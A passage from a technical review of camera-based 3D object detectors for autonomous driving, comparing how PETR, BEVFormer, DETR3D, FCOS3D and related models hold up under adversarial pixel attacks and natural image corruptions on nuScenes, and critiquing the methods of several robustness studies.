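*PETRv2* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) added an earlier set of six images, taken about 1.25 seconds before the current set at test time. It converts the 3D coordinates of the earlier rays so that they are relative to the car's current position, rather than shifting features as BEVDet4D does, and then computes their embeddings as usual. The queries attend to the features of both frames.

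PETRv2 also multiplies the embedding by weights that it computes from the image:

$$e = \sigma\big(\xi(f)\big) \odot \psi(p_1, \dots, p_{64})$$

Here ξ is another small network, σ is the sigmoid, which keeps each weight between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. The idea is that the image contains hints, about depth for instance, that the ray alone lacks. These are the results with a VoVNet-99 backbone and 800 × 320 images:

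| Version | mAP | NDS | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETR | 37.9 | 43.4 | 0.838 |
| PETR with image-dependent embedding | 38.1 | 44.9 | 0.736 |
| Two frames, not aligned | 38.4 | 46.1 | 0.605 |
| Two frames, aligned | 39.3 | 48.2 | 0.429 |
| Two frames, aligned, with image-dependent embedding | 40.1 | 49.6 | 0.394 |

Of the 6.2 points gained in NDS, 4.4 come from better velocity estimates, so PETRv2's NDS is exposed in the same way as BEVDet4D's.

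In PETRv2, unlike in PETR, a pixel change can alter the embedding itself. This gives an attacker another way to affect the output, although the sigmoid means that the image can only scale each channel down. The image-dependent embedding also reduced the loss in accuracy when the calibration was wrong. Liu and colleagues rotated one randomly chosen camera by up to 8 degrees around each axis without updating the calibration given to the detector. PETR lost 6.3 points of mAP, PETR with the image-dependent embedding lost 4.7, and the full PETRv2 lost 4.1. Most of the benefit therefore came from the embedding rather than the second frame.

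Other sensor faults reduced accuracy more. Losing the rear camera, which has the widest view, lowered PETRv2's mAP by 13.2 points, and losing the front camera lowered it by 5.1. Losing one of the other four lowered it by 2.9 on average. Attention to all six images helps little here, because neighbouring views overlap too little to replace a lost one. Images that arrived 0.083 seconds late lowered mAP by 3.2 points and NDS by 8.4. Liu and colleagues tested only sensor faults, not gradient attacks.

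### Later detectors based on PETR

*Exploring Object-Centric Temporal Modeling for Efficient Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (2023) introduced StreamPETR, which carries object queries over from earlier frames in a memory queue, so it doesn't have to attend to the old images again. The paper reports gains of 11.4 points in mAP and 13.1 in NDS over Focal-PETR, a single-frame relative of PETR. Most later members of the family build on StreamPETR. *RoPETR* (2025) changes how the queries encode position and time. Its strongest version reached 64.8 mAP and 70.9 NDS on the nuScenes test set, a record at the time according to the paper. The original PETR's best NDS on that set was 50.4, with 44.1 mAP, though the gap is partly due to RoPETR's much larger backbone.

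Some successors to PETR changed its position embedding. 3DPPE replaces the ray with a single 3D point from predicted depth, so it depends on a depth estimate, as BEVDet does. *CAPE* argues that coordinates relative to the car make learning harder because each camera has a different pose, so it uses coordinates relative to each camera. RayDN keeps the embedding but adds false objects along the camera rays during training, so that the detector learns to reject duplicates at the wrong depth.

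NVIDIA's *Foundation4D*, from October 2026, still decodes boxes from PETR-style queries and reports the highest mAP on nuScenes among the methods it compares. However, it uses the sparse deformable attention also found in BEVFormer, and it combines information from different cameras and frames in the backbone. Findings about PETR's dense attention may therefore not apply to it.

The original PETR is no longer competitive in accuracy but remains a common reference. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) uses it alongside BEVDet to test how different camera arrangements affect detectors, and *Distortion-Aware PETR for BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole-Fisheye Cameras* (2026) adapts it to fisheye lenses. Researchers are also trying to make the PETR family run on car hardware. In *FQ-PETR*, Yu, Shu and colleagues (2025) replaced the embedding with one that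 has a smaller range. They report that PETR, PETRv2 and StreamPETR then lose less than 1% of their accuracy in 8-bit arithmetic, and that latency falls by up to 75%.

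## Seven detectors under bounded pixel noise

Zhu and colleagues ran the most detailed pixel-noise comparison of these detectors, though it leaves out PETR. They attacked FCOS3D, BEVDet, BEVDepth, DETR3D and BEVFormer, along with TransFusion and BEVFusion, which combine cameras with lidar. They chose these seven to compare detectors with and without a BEV grid, and with and without attention.

### How the attacks worked

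All scores come from the nuScenes validation set. The attacks were white-box and untargeted, so they raised the detector's training loss without aiming for a particular mistake. The team ran both FGSM and ten-step PGD at budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Because larger networks tend to be more robust, they picked models of similar size. The five camera-only detectors have between 48 and 60 million parameters.

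An 8-bit image stores pixel values as whole numbers, so rounding would erase any change smaller than 0.5. The results at 0.1 and 0.2 therefore show how sensitive a network is, but an 8-bit image could not store perturbations that small.

Each attack used the target model's own loss, and these losses differ. FCOS3D's loss includes attributes and velocity. Any part of the perturbation that worsens those predictions can lower NDS but not mAP, so FCOS3D may keep more mAP here than it would under an attack on classes and positions alone.

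The detectors were also trained differently. Zhu and colleagues consider the differences insignificant within each group of comparable models, which is fair for DETR3D and BEVFormer. But FCOS3D trained for 12 epochs with plain stochastic gradient descent, while BEVDet and BEVDepth trained for 24 with AdamW and more augmentation. BEVDet and BEVDepth also received much smaller images, although Zhu and colleagues found that a higher resolution didn't change the overall result.

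### Scores at budgets of 0.1 and 1

The table gives mAP followed by NDS for the camera-only detectors. The last column is the share of clean mAP that each kept at a budget of 0.1.

| Detector | Clean | PGD, budget 0.1 | PGD, budget 1 | mAP kept at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 29.8 / 37.7 | 25.4 / 33.6 | 9.3 / 19.1 | 85% |
| BEVDet | 29.2 / 37.2 | 17.2 / 26.2 | 3.3 / 6.8 | 59% |
| BEVDepth | 33.2 / 40.4 | 21.0 / 29.8 | 3.7 / 7.0 | 63% |
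| DETR3D | 34.7 / 42.2 | 19.5 / 29.6 | 1.8 / 15.9 | 56% |
| BEVFormer | 37.0 / 47.9 | 15.7 / 26.6 | 1.6 / 11.7 | 42% |

A noise budget of 0.1, which is 0.04% of the range of pixel values, cuts BEVFormer's mAP by more than half. BEVFormer has the highest mAP on clean images but the lowest at both budgets. FCOS3D ranks near the bottom on clean images but leads on both scores under noise. At a budget of 1, it is the only camera-only detector with an mAP above 4.

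At a budget of 1, the ranking below FCOS3D depends on the metric. By mAP, the two other convolutional detectors, BEVDepth (3.7) and BEVDet (3.3), come next, and the transformer-based detectors come last. By NDS, DETR3D (15.9) and BEVFormer (11.7) come next, ahead of BEVDepth (7.0) and BEVDet (6.8). The two rankings would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether attention helps.

(The main text of the paper gives BEVFormer's mAP under PGD at this budget as 6.3. According to the full tables in its appendix, 6.3 is the FGSM result and the PGD result is 1.6.)

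### What is left in DETR3D's NDS

For DETR3D at a budget of 1, mAP contributes 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.90 points to NDS, so the remaining 15.00 must come from the error terms.

| Detector | From mAP, budget 1 | From error terms, budget 1 | From error terms, clean | Share of NDS from error terms, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 4.65 | 14.45 | 22.80 | 76% |
| BEVDet | 1.65 | 5.15 | 22.60 | 76% |
| BEVDepth | 1.85 | 5.15 | 23.80 | 74% |
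| DETR3D | 0.90 | 15.00 | 24.85 | 94% |
| BEVFormer | 0.80 | 10.90 | 29.40 | 93% |

DETR3D has a lower mAP than BEVDet, so its higher NDS comes entirely from more accurate estimates of size, heading, speed and other properties for the boxes that still match an object.

The error terms do partly reflect detection, because nuScenes sets all the errors for a class to 1 when recall stays below 10%. DETR3D kept 15.00 of its 24.85 points, or 60%. If its matched boxes were as accurate as before the attack, about six of the ten classes still reached 10% recall. The same estimate for BEVDet gives about two. Both estimates are rough, since the attack may also have made the matched boxes less accurate.

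So DETR3D probably still places boxes near some objects in most classes, but its AP for those classes is close to zero. This means that either recall is barely above 10% or false boxes greatly outnumber correct ones, and in both cases the detections would be of little use for deciding whether to brake.

### Why FGSM can weaken as the budget grows

Every perturbation that a budget of 4 allows is also allowed at 8. The true worst case can therefore only stay the same or get worse as the budget increases. Under FGSM, though, some of the detectors recovered:

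| Detector | FGSM mAP, budget 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | PGD mAP, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 16.9 | 14.9 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 1.2 |
| BEVDet | 6.1 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| BEVDepth | 7.9 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| DETR3D | 10.4 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| BEVFormer | 6.3 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| TransFusion | 60.9 | 60.4 | 60.6 | 61.4 | 28.3 |
| BEVFusion | 48.1 | 46.2 | 46.9 | 50.6 | 7.5 |

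Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a highly non-linear loss, on which a single large step can overshoot. Suppose that changing the pixels by r in the direction of the gradient raises the loss by r − r²/4. FGSM then raises the loss by 0.75 at a budget of 1 and by 1 at a budget of 2. At a budget of 4 it doesn't raise the loss at all, because it steps too far past the peak at 2. PGD, with the same budget of 4, would stay near the peak.

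The recovery appears in all four detectors with transformer blocks and in none of the three convolutional ones. This may be because attention weights, sampling positions and the one-to-one matching of queries to objects can change abruptly as the image changes, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

Whatever the cause, FGSM makes DETR3D look more robust than it is. At a budget of 8, DETR3D keeps 12.3 mAP under FGSM and BEVDet keeps 3.4, but under PGD they fall to 0.3 and 0.2. Even at a budget of 1, DETR3D ranks second among the camera-only detectors under FGSM and second to last under PGD. At 0.1, the step is too short to overshoot by much, and the two attacks give mAP values within 2 points of each other for every camera-only detector.

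### The argument from redundant BEV features

Zhu and colleagues conclude from these results that BEV grids make detectors more vulnerable to adversarial noise. They compare FCOS3D with BEVDet and BEVDepth, DETR3D with BEVFormer, and TransFusion with BEVFusion. In each comparison, the detectors with a grid have lower mAP under both attacks at every budget.

To find the cause, they attacked DETR3D and BEVFormer with PGD at a budget of 1. On 200 samples they measured how much the backbone's features F changed, using the normalised mean squared error. In its usual form this is

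$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\|F' - F\|^2}{\|F\|^2}$$

where F′ stands for the features under attack. The average was 4.75 for DETR3D and 4.80 for BEVFormer, so the team looked for the cause in BEVFormer's grid.

In their example, activations in the grid grow where there are no objects as the attack proceeds, and BEVFormer predicts many boxes there. Their explanation is that a grid represents the whole space around the car, including the empty parts, which gives an attacker redundant features to corrupt. Even if every vehicle and pedestrian in an average frame were the size of a car, they would fill only around 2% of BEVFormer's cells.

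The feature measurement is weaker evidence than it looks because NMSE gives the size of a change but not its direction. If the original features are (2, 1), adding (2, 0) and adding (0, 2) both give an NMSE of 0.8, but only adding (2, 0) would affect a later stage that uses just the first number. Each attack followed the gradient of its own detector, so it would have pushed the features in whatever direction degraded that detector's output most.

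The budget of 1 is also an awkward choice because the two detectors have almost the same mAP there (1.8 and 1.6), which leaves little difference in lost detections to explain. The gap is much wider at 0.1, where DETR3D has 19.5 and BEVFormer 15.7. An NMSE of 4.75 means the change is about 2.2 times as large as the original features, and almost any later stage would struggle with such input.

DETR3D has no grid to display, so there is no comparable picture for its false boxes, but its scores suggest that it may produce many of them too. Both detectors decode their boxes from 900 object queries, so the grid doesn't let BEVFormer propose more boxes. A direct test would be to restore the empty cells in BEVFormer's grid to their clean values during an attack and check whether mAP recovers.

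A simple table of the mAP kept at a budget of 0.1 raises another difficulty:

| | No BEV grid | BEV grid |
|---|---|---|
| No attention | FCOS3D: 85% | BEVDet: 59%, BEVDepth: 63% |
| Attention | DETR3D: 56% | BEVFormer: 42% |

Among the convolutional detectors, those with a grid kept 22 to 26 percentage points less of their performance than FCOS3D. Among the transformer-based detectors, having a grid is associated with a loss of 14 points. But using a transformer is associated with an equally large loss, of 29 points without a grid and 17 to 21 with one. DETR3D has no grid and still kept slightly less than BEVDet. If the grid were the main weakness, DETR3D should have been closer to FCOS3D.

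These figures don't show that attention is the cause either. Each cell has only one or two detectors, and FCOS3D is the only one of the five that processes each camera separately. Its lead may come more from that than from its lack of a grid. The classification by Xie and colleagues would separate FCOS3D from the other four for this reason.

Zhu and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference between the two detectors that use lidar. With PGD on the images at a budget of 1, TransFusion's mAP fell from 67.2 to 48.7 and BEVFusion's from 68.5 to 30.7. BEVFusion relies more on the images because it merges both sensors before it looks for objects, whereas TransFusion finds its initial candidates from lidar alone. When the team perturbed only the lidar points, BEVFusion was the more robust of the two, which would be unexpected if its grid were fragile in itself.

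Perturbations built on one detector and tested on the others worked better between similar architectures, and whether the detectors used BEV features made no significant difference. If all BEV grids shared a particular weakness, one might expect perturbations to transfer more easily between detectors that use them.

The pattern is consistent across the three comparisons, but the mechanism remains unproven.

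### Are the transformer-based detectors less robust?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that transformer designs improve accuracy and resistance to natural corruption, but are not more adversarially robust than purely convolutional ones. The pixel-noise results support the conclusion about adversarial robustness, since FCOS3D beat both transformer-based detectors under PGD at every budget and on both scores.

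The stronger claim, that attention makes these detectors less robust, fits the mAP results at a budget of 1 and the share of mAP kept at a budget of 0.1. It doesn't fit NDS at a budget of 1, where DETR3D and BEVFormer score well above BEVDet and BEVDepth. Neither claim extends to detectors that use attention to extract image features, because DETR3D and BEVFormer have convolutional backbones.

### Pixel-noise tests from 2025 and 2026

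Few newer studies have repeated this kind of test. According to *CMS-Attack*, a paper on fooling detectors that combine lidar and cameras, attacks on camera images usually use patches or textures, and comparatively few target 3D perception directly. Work that involves pixel noise often measures something else. For example, *SABER* (2025) fine-tuned a BEVDet on PGD images with a budget of 8, then tested it against adversarial objects placed in the scene.

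*Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yang, Wang and colleagues) reports that BEVDet's AP on cars and pedestrians fell to zero in a driving simulator. The project's final report, *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu, 2025), labels this a patch attack. The result is easy to mistake for a pixel-noise test because the first paper describes both pixel and patch attacks.

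Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, did perturb whole images. They tested FCOS3D and PGD-Det on nuScenes with a budget of 5, using FGSM, ten-step PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for a harmful perturbation by numerical optimisation. The table gives mAP followed by NDS:

| Attack | FCOS3D | PGD-Det |
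|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 / 37.7 | 31.7 / 39.3 |
| FGSM | 8.3 / 21.4 | 8.8 / 18.0 |
| PGD, ten steps | 3.9 / 18.7 | 19.6 / 31.4 |
| C&W | 2.6 / 7.2 | 2.7 / 8.3 |

PGD-Det kept 19.6 mAP under ten-step PGD but only 8.8 under FGSM, although PGD is normally the stronger attack. C&W reduced it to 2.7, so ten-step PGD evidently missed more damaging perturbations within the budget. When Li and colleagues increased the number of steps, PGD-Det and FCOS3D both got worse, PGD-Det more slowly. A detector can therefore look robust because the attack ran for too few steps, and the ten-step results for the other detectors may also overstate their robustness.

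FCOS3D has identical clean scores here and in the study by Zhu and colleagues, so both teams probably used the same trained model. But FGSM at a budget of 5 reduced it to 8.3 mAP here, while in the earlier study it kept 14.2 at a budget of 4 and 13.9 at 8. The details of an attack can evidently matter as much as the difference between two architectures, so it is risky to combine scores from separate papers into one ranking.

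Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test, in *RESBev*, on a larger BEVFormer with a clean NDS of 51.8. Averaged over budgets of 1, 2 and 4, its NDS fell to 30.1 under FGSM and 28.2 under PGD. Averaged over budgets of 4, 8 and 16, it fell to 22.8 under C&W. They didn't report mAP. The smaller BEVFormer in the earlier study averaged an NDS of only 8.5 under PGD over budgets of 1, 2 and 4.

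The larger model may be somewhat more robust, but the attack loss probably explains more of the difference. Zhuo and colleagues describe a loss for segmentation, in which the model marks the areas of ground occupied by vehicles. It penalises overlap with the true vehicle areas and, for PGD, rewards false vehicles elsewhere. If they used the same loss against the detector, it was poorly suited to a model that outputs boxes.

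Their main interest was a defence that predicts the current BEV grid from the previous one and the car's movement, then uses the prediction to select plausible features from the perturbed grid. With it, BEVFormer scored 50.2 NDS under both FGSM and PGD. This score would show real robustness only if the attacker had optimised the perturbation against the whole detector, including the defence.

For segmentation itself, the loss suits the task. The scores below are the overlap between predicted and true vehicle areas, in percent, averaged over the same three budgets:

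| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Share kept under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 33.0 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 28% |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 13.2 | 11.9 | 21% |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 9.9 | 7.7 | 18% |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 21.5 | 18.7 | 40% |

All four models build a BEV grid, and Zhuo and colleagues classify the first three as relatives of Lift-Splat-Shoot. BEVFormer, the attention-based model, kept the largest share of its segmentation score, but in the detection study it kept a smaller share of its mAP than BEVDet or BEVDepth. The tasks and attacks differ too much for one result to refute the other, but the segmentation scores don't support the idea that filling a grid by attention is always more fragile.

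## Attacks on class labels and on box positions

None of the pixel-noise results so far covers PETR. Xie and colleagues attacked PETR, FCOS3D, BEVDet, DETR3D and several related detectors, in 17 configurations. They used separate attacks to change the classes a detector assigns and the positions of its boxes.

### Two attack losses

Both attacks begin by matching predicted boxes to true objects by centre distance, as nuScenes does. The class attack then raises the cross-entropy, which in its usual form is

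$$L_{\text{class}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

where N is the number of objects and p_i is the probability that the matched box gives to the correct class. The position attack raises a sum of absolute errors:

$$L_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i-\mathbf{x}_i\|_1 + \|\hat\theta_i-\theta_i\|_1 + \|\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i-\mathbf{v}_i\|_1\Big)$$

Here **x** is the location, θ the heading and **v** the velocity, and hats mark predictions. "Position attack" is shorthand, because the loss also covers heading and velocity, though not box size.

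Suppose a detector gets a pedestrian's box exactly right and gives the correct class a probability of 0.8. If the class attack lowers that probability to 0.1, the loss for this object rises from 0.22 to 2.30. If another class now has the highest score, the unmoved box counts as a false detection and the pedestrian is missed at all four distance thresholds. If the position attack instead moves the box 1.5 metres along one axis, turns it by 0.3 radians and changes one velocity component by 0.5 metres per second, the loss rises from 0 to 2.3. This is a slightly larger increase, but the box still counts as a correct detection at the 2 and 4 metre thresholds.

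Neither loss includes predicted boxes that match no true object. Zhu and colleagues increased the detector's whole training loss, which also rises with false detections on empty ground. In the attacks by Xie and colleagues, such detections can only be a side effect, and the attack stops once no prediction matches a true object. A box that the position attack has pushed beyond the matching distance also drops out of the loss, so the attack no longer pushes it farther. If the matching distance is less than 4 metres, such a box could still count as a correct detection at the loosest evaluation threshold.

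### Why short runs leave most of the budget unused

The pixel attacks use PGD with a budget of 5, a step size of 0.1 and between 1 and 50 steps, starting from Gaussian noise. Xie and colleagues don't state the pixel scale, but a budget of 5 only makes sense for values between 0 and 255.

Apart from the starting noise, 10 such steps can change a value by at most a fifth of the budget. Even 50 steps reach the full budget of 5 only if the gradient keeps the same sign throughout. If it pushes a value up for 30 steps and down for 20, the net change is 1.

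The published scores are averages over runs of different lengths, with 14 runs for the class attack. In the first version of the paper, Xie and colleagues noted that nearly all mAP values fell to zero within 20 steps under class attacks. The averages therefore depend mostly on the short runs and measure how fast a detector fails. For example, a detector that scored 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 in the five shortest runs and zero in the other nine would average 7.1, even though its mAP at the full budget was zero.

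Xie and colleagues attacked each camera individually because neighbouring camera views barely overlap. They presumably still perturbed all six images, since a detector with five clean images would have kept most of its mAP.

### Clean and attacked scores come from different data

The clean scores come from the full nuScenes validation set, but the attacked scores come from nuScenes-mini, a subset used to save computing time. The full validation set has 6,019 samples of six images each, according to Weights & Biases' *The nuScenes Dataset*. The subset has 484 images, according to Xie and colleagues, equivalent to about 81 samples. At two annotated samples per second, that is roughly 40 seconds of driving, the length of two nuScenes scenes.

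Dividing an attacked score on the subset by a clean score on the full set is therefore misleading. DETR3D has a clean mAP of 34.7 on the full set and averages 14.5 on the subset under position attacks, so it appears to keep 42% of its mAP. The true share would be 52% if its clean mAP on the subset were 28, and 36% if it were 40.

Two scenes may not contain all ten classes. In the study's results for its other pixel attacks, every detector has a mean scale error of at least 0.47. The mean would be about 0.47 if three classes had the maximum error of 1 and the other seven had an error of 0.25. Either missing classes or the attacks themselves could produce errors like these.

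Comparisons between detectors are safer, because all were tested on the same images. But with so few scenes and a single random seed, a difference of less than a point between two detectors means little.

### Average scores under each objective

The table gives average scores under pixel attacks for one or two versions of each detector. BEVFormer ran without information from earlier frames.

| Detector | mAP, class attack | mAP, position attack | NDS, class attack | NDS, position attack |
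|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 8.6 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 11.0 |
| PGD-Det | 9.5 | 6.9 | 17.0 | 11.1 |
| BEVDet-R101 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 11.2 | 14.1 |
| BEVDepth-R101 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 14.4 | 16.9 |
| DETR3D | 8.0 | 14.5 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| PETR-R50 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 12.6 | 11.7 |
| PETR-VoVNet | 8.8 | 8.4 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| BEVFormer-Base | 6.2 | 8.9 | 15.6 | 13.9 |

The eight mAP values lie within 4 points of each other under class attacks but spread over more than 9 points under position attacks. The ranking also changes, with FCOS3D falling from third under class attacks to last under position attacks and BEVDepth rising from fifth to first.

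Xie and colleagues conclude that class attacks do more harm than position attacks. Measured by mAP, this is true of most detectors, but FCOS3D, PGD-Det and, marginally, PETR-VoVNet lose more to position attacks. Measured by NDS, BEVFormer and PETR-R50 do too. NDS also counts heading and velocity, both of which the position attack targets.

FCOS3D's sensitivity to depth errors probably explains its weakness under position attacks, since the position loss gives an attacker a direct gradient for increasing those errors. This isn't proven, because the results don't separate depth from FCOS3D's other position output, the offset in the image.

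BEVDet and BEVDepth may do well partly because the attack is poorly suited to them. Their detection head picks the highest-scoring cells on the grid and adds a small predicted offset to each. Picking a cell isn't differentiable, so the gradient of the position loss acts on the offset and can't directly move the box to another cell. An attack that raised the score of a wrong cell 10 metres away might displace boxes much more effectively. DETR3D and PETR predict positions directly from their queries, so they have no such step.

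Xie and colleagues report that BEV-based detectors, among which they include DETR3D and PETR, resist position attacks better than FCOS3D and PGD-Det, which process each camera separately. BEVDepth's NDS of 16.9 is 53% higher than PGD-Det's. The BEV-based detectors have higher mAP in every configuration, but BEVDet with a Swin-Tiny backbone averages an NDS of 10.6, slightly below both FCOS3D and PGD-Det.

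Later papers do not always distinguish attacks on class labels from attacks on box positions. *SABER* says earlier pixel and patch studies found that BEV representations generally improve robustness. But Xie and colleagues saw no such advantage under class attacks, and Zhu and colleagues found the detectors with a BEV grid more vulnerable.

### DETR3D and PETR behave differently

DETR3D and PETR are both transformer-based and decode boxes from object queries. Under class attacks, however, DETR3D's mAP is closer to FCOS3D's (0.7 points away) than to PETR-R50's (2.4 points). Under position attacks, DETR3D's mAP is well above both, and PETR-R50's is closer to FCOS3D's (2.7 points away) than to DETR3D's (6.7 points).

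PETR-R50 has a smaller backbone than DETR3D and receives smaller images, so the two aren't evenly matched. PETR-VoVNet has 83 million parameters to DETR3D's 54 million. It does slightly better than DETR3D under class attacks but trails it by 6 points under position attacks, so backbone size alone doesn't explain the gap.

PETR may be less robust to these attacks than DETR3D because its dense attention may let an attacker disrupt a query from more places in the images than DETR3D's sparse sampling does. But differences in training or image size could also explain the gap, and no one has tested a detector that differs from DETR3D only in how its queries get information from the images.

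### AutoPGD: a step size that adapts

Plain PGD can miss harmful perturbations if its step size is badly chosen. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, also warn against judging an attack by its number of steps, because the loss often stops rising after a few steps. Very small steps avoid this plateau but don't find better perturbations. Croce and Hein designed AutoPGD to choose the step size as it runs.

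It starts with large steps, which explore the permitted range, and shortens them when progress slows. Each update also keeps some of the previous movement:

$$r_{k+1} = \text{Proj}_\epsilon\big(r_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1} - r_k) + 0.25\,(r_k - r_{k-1})\big)$$

where r_k is the current perturbation and z_{k+1} is the one that plain PGD would reach next. At certain checkpoints, AutoPGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has stopped improving since the last checkpoint and the step size hasn't changed there. After halving, it goes back to the most harmful perturbation found so far. In a run of ten steps, Croce and Hein's formula places checkpoints after steps 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so one unsuccessful step among the first three is enough to halve the step size.

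Xie and colleagues ran AutoPGD for ten steps, with an initial step of 1, or 0.2 times the budget. They state that they followed the original configuration closely, but Croce and Hein start with a step of twice the budget, which would be 10 here. The smaller step weakens the initial exploration. But it is still ten times the step in the plain PGD runs, so AutoPGD can use the full budget in five steps, while plain PGD needs fifty. A comparison of the two attacks after ten steps therefore reflects AutoPGD's larger steps as well as its better method.

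AutoPGD is one part of AutoAttack, which also includes an attack that uses no gradients. Such an attack can expose a model that seems robust only because its gradients are hard for attacks to use. Xie and colleagues used AutoPGD alone because AutoAttack was designed for image classification, so their results don't include that check.

They also ran FGSM and C&W. The table shows mAP for all three attacks, and a dash means the study has no result:

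| Detector | AutoPGD | FGSM, class | FGSM, position | C&W, class | C&W, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 5.1 | 11.0 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| PGD-Det | 5.4 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| BEVDet | 2.0 | 6.0 | 12.5 | – | – |
| DETR3D | 5.2 | 14.1 | 21.0 | 20.3 | – |
| PETR | 0.9 | 7.1 | 12.7 | – | – |

It is unclear whether the AutoPGD attack targeted classes or positions, and the versions of PETR and BEVDet are not given for any of the results. Under AutoPGD, DETR3D, FCOS3D and PGD-Det score within 0.3 points of each other, while PETR loses nearly all of its mAP. In all three columns that include PETR, its mAP is closer to the convolutional BEVDet's than to DETR3D's.

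Under AutoPGD, PGD-Det has the highest NDS (17.0), followed by FCOS3D (15.6), DETR3D (13.7), PETR (8.8) and BEVDet (7.7). DETR3D matches FCOS3D in mAP but has a lower NDS, mainly because its attribute and translation errors are larger.

Under FGSM, DETR3D appears to be clearly the most robust of the five models, with 14.1 mAP under the class attack and 21.0 under the position attack, but it loses this lead under AutoPGD. FGSM also overstated DETR3D's robustness in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

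When they target class labels, C&W and FGSM differ in their effect on individual detectors, although Xie and colleagues describe them as about equally effective. DETR3D scores 6 points higher under C&W than under FGSM, while FCOS3D scores 4 points lower. DETR3D's 20.3 is the only C&W result for a transformer-based detector. It is weak evidence that DETR3D resists the attack, because C&W can stop well short of the most harmful perturbation if its settings don't suit the model.

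Even AutoPGD is probably far from the worst case. At a budget of 5 it left DETR3D with 5.2 mAP, but Zhu and colleagues' ten-step PGD left it with 1.8 mAP at a budget of 1. Both teams report the same clean scores for DETR3D, so they probably attacked the same trained model. Differences in the data may account for part of the gap. But a loss that covers only matched boxes, and so doesn't reward false detections where there are no objects, could easily make an attack with five times the budget less damaging.

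### The revised claim about depth-free detectors

Xie and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in January 2023 and revised it a year later, when it appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They changed one of their main findings between the two versions. They first wrote that detectors without explicit depth estimation "do not show superior robustness", but in the published abstract they wrote that such detectors "have the potential to show stronger robustness".

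The study's depth-free detectors, DETR3D, PETR and BEVFormer, are also its transformer-based detectors. The revision is therefore directly relevant to whether attention makes a detector more or less vulnerable.

The average scores under PGD are the same in both versions, so new PGD measurements can't have caused the change. The published version adds tests with AutoPGD, FGSM and C&W, and plots that compare the NDS of depth-free and depth-based detectors separately for each objective. For position attacks, the earlier argument relied on mAP curves, in which depth-based detectors did at least as well as depth-free ones.

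The choice of score and the makeup of the groups both affect the comparison. These are averages over all the configurations that use only the current frame:

| Group | mAP, class | NDS, class | mAP, position | NDS, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D, PETR and BEVFormer (six versions) | 6.5 | 15.5 | 10.6 | 14.6 |
| BEVDet and BEVDepth (five versions) | 5.4 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14.1 |
| BEVDet and BEVDepth plus FCOS3D and PGD-Det | 6.5 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 13.2 |

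Under class attacks, the depth-free detectors lead BEVDet and BEVDepth by 4.4 points in NDS but only 1.1 in mAP. Xie and colleagues count only depth estimates that help build a BEV representation, so they put FCOS3D and PGD-Det in neither group. But both detectors estimate depth, and adding them to the group with BEVDet and BEVDepth turns the comparison into one between transformer-based and convolutional detectors. The lead in mAP then disappears, and the lead in NDS shrinks to 2.9 points.

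One of the six depth-free versions is a BEVFormer-Small that scores only 13.2 mAP on clean images because it doesn't use earlier frames. If this model were excluded, the transformer-based group would average 7.3 mAP under class attacks and 11.0 under position attacks, ahead of the complete convolutional group by 0.8 and 1.4 points. Because excluding one model shifts the averages this much, they can't support a general claim about attention.

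Xie and colleagues see a general advantage for depth-free detectors only under class attacks. They note that under position attacks, accurate depth estimation can let a depth-based detector outperform some depth-free ones. They base their claim that depth-free detectors have potential on DETR3D, which they consider the most robust. PETR's results support this claim much less, because both of its versions have a lower mAP than BEVDet-R101 under position attacks.

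## Blur, colour and geometric changes, random and worst-case

Natural corruptions, such as noise, blur and bad light, can rank detectors very differently from attacks. FCOS3D kept the most mAP of the camera-only detectors under PGD, yet it had the lowest mAP of these three when Zhu and colleagues added random Gaussian noise at severity level 3:

| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP under Gaussian noise | Share kept |
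|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 29.8 | 2.7 | 9% |
| BEVDet | 29.2 | 3.3 | 11% |
| DETR3D | 34.7 | 15.7 | 45% |

This fits Zhu and colleagues' view that transformer designs resist natural corruption better, although DETR3D was the only one of the three trained with random changes in brightness and colour. DETR3D's lead also depends on the type of corruption. Under pixelation, which merges small blocks of pixels into single colours, BEVDet and DETR3D score nearly the same. BEVDet shrinks its images to less than half size, so pixelation may mostly remove detail the model never uses.

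*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (Dong, 2023) tested 24 detectors, some of which also use lidar. The camera-only detectors were "extremely vulnerable" to corrupted images, and corruptions from motion did the most harm to all models.

### RoboBEV: eight corruptions and two relative scores

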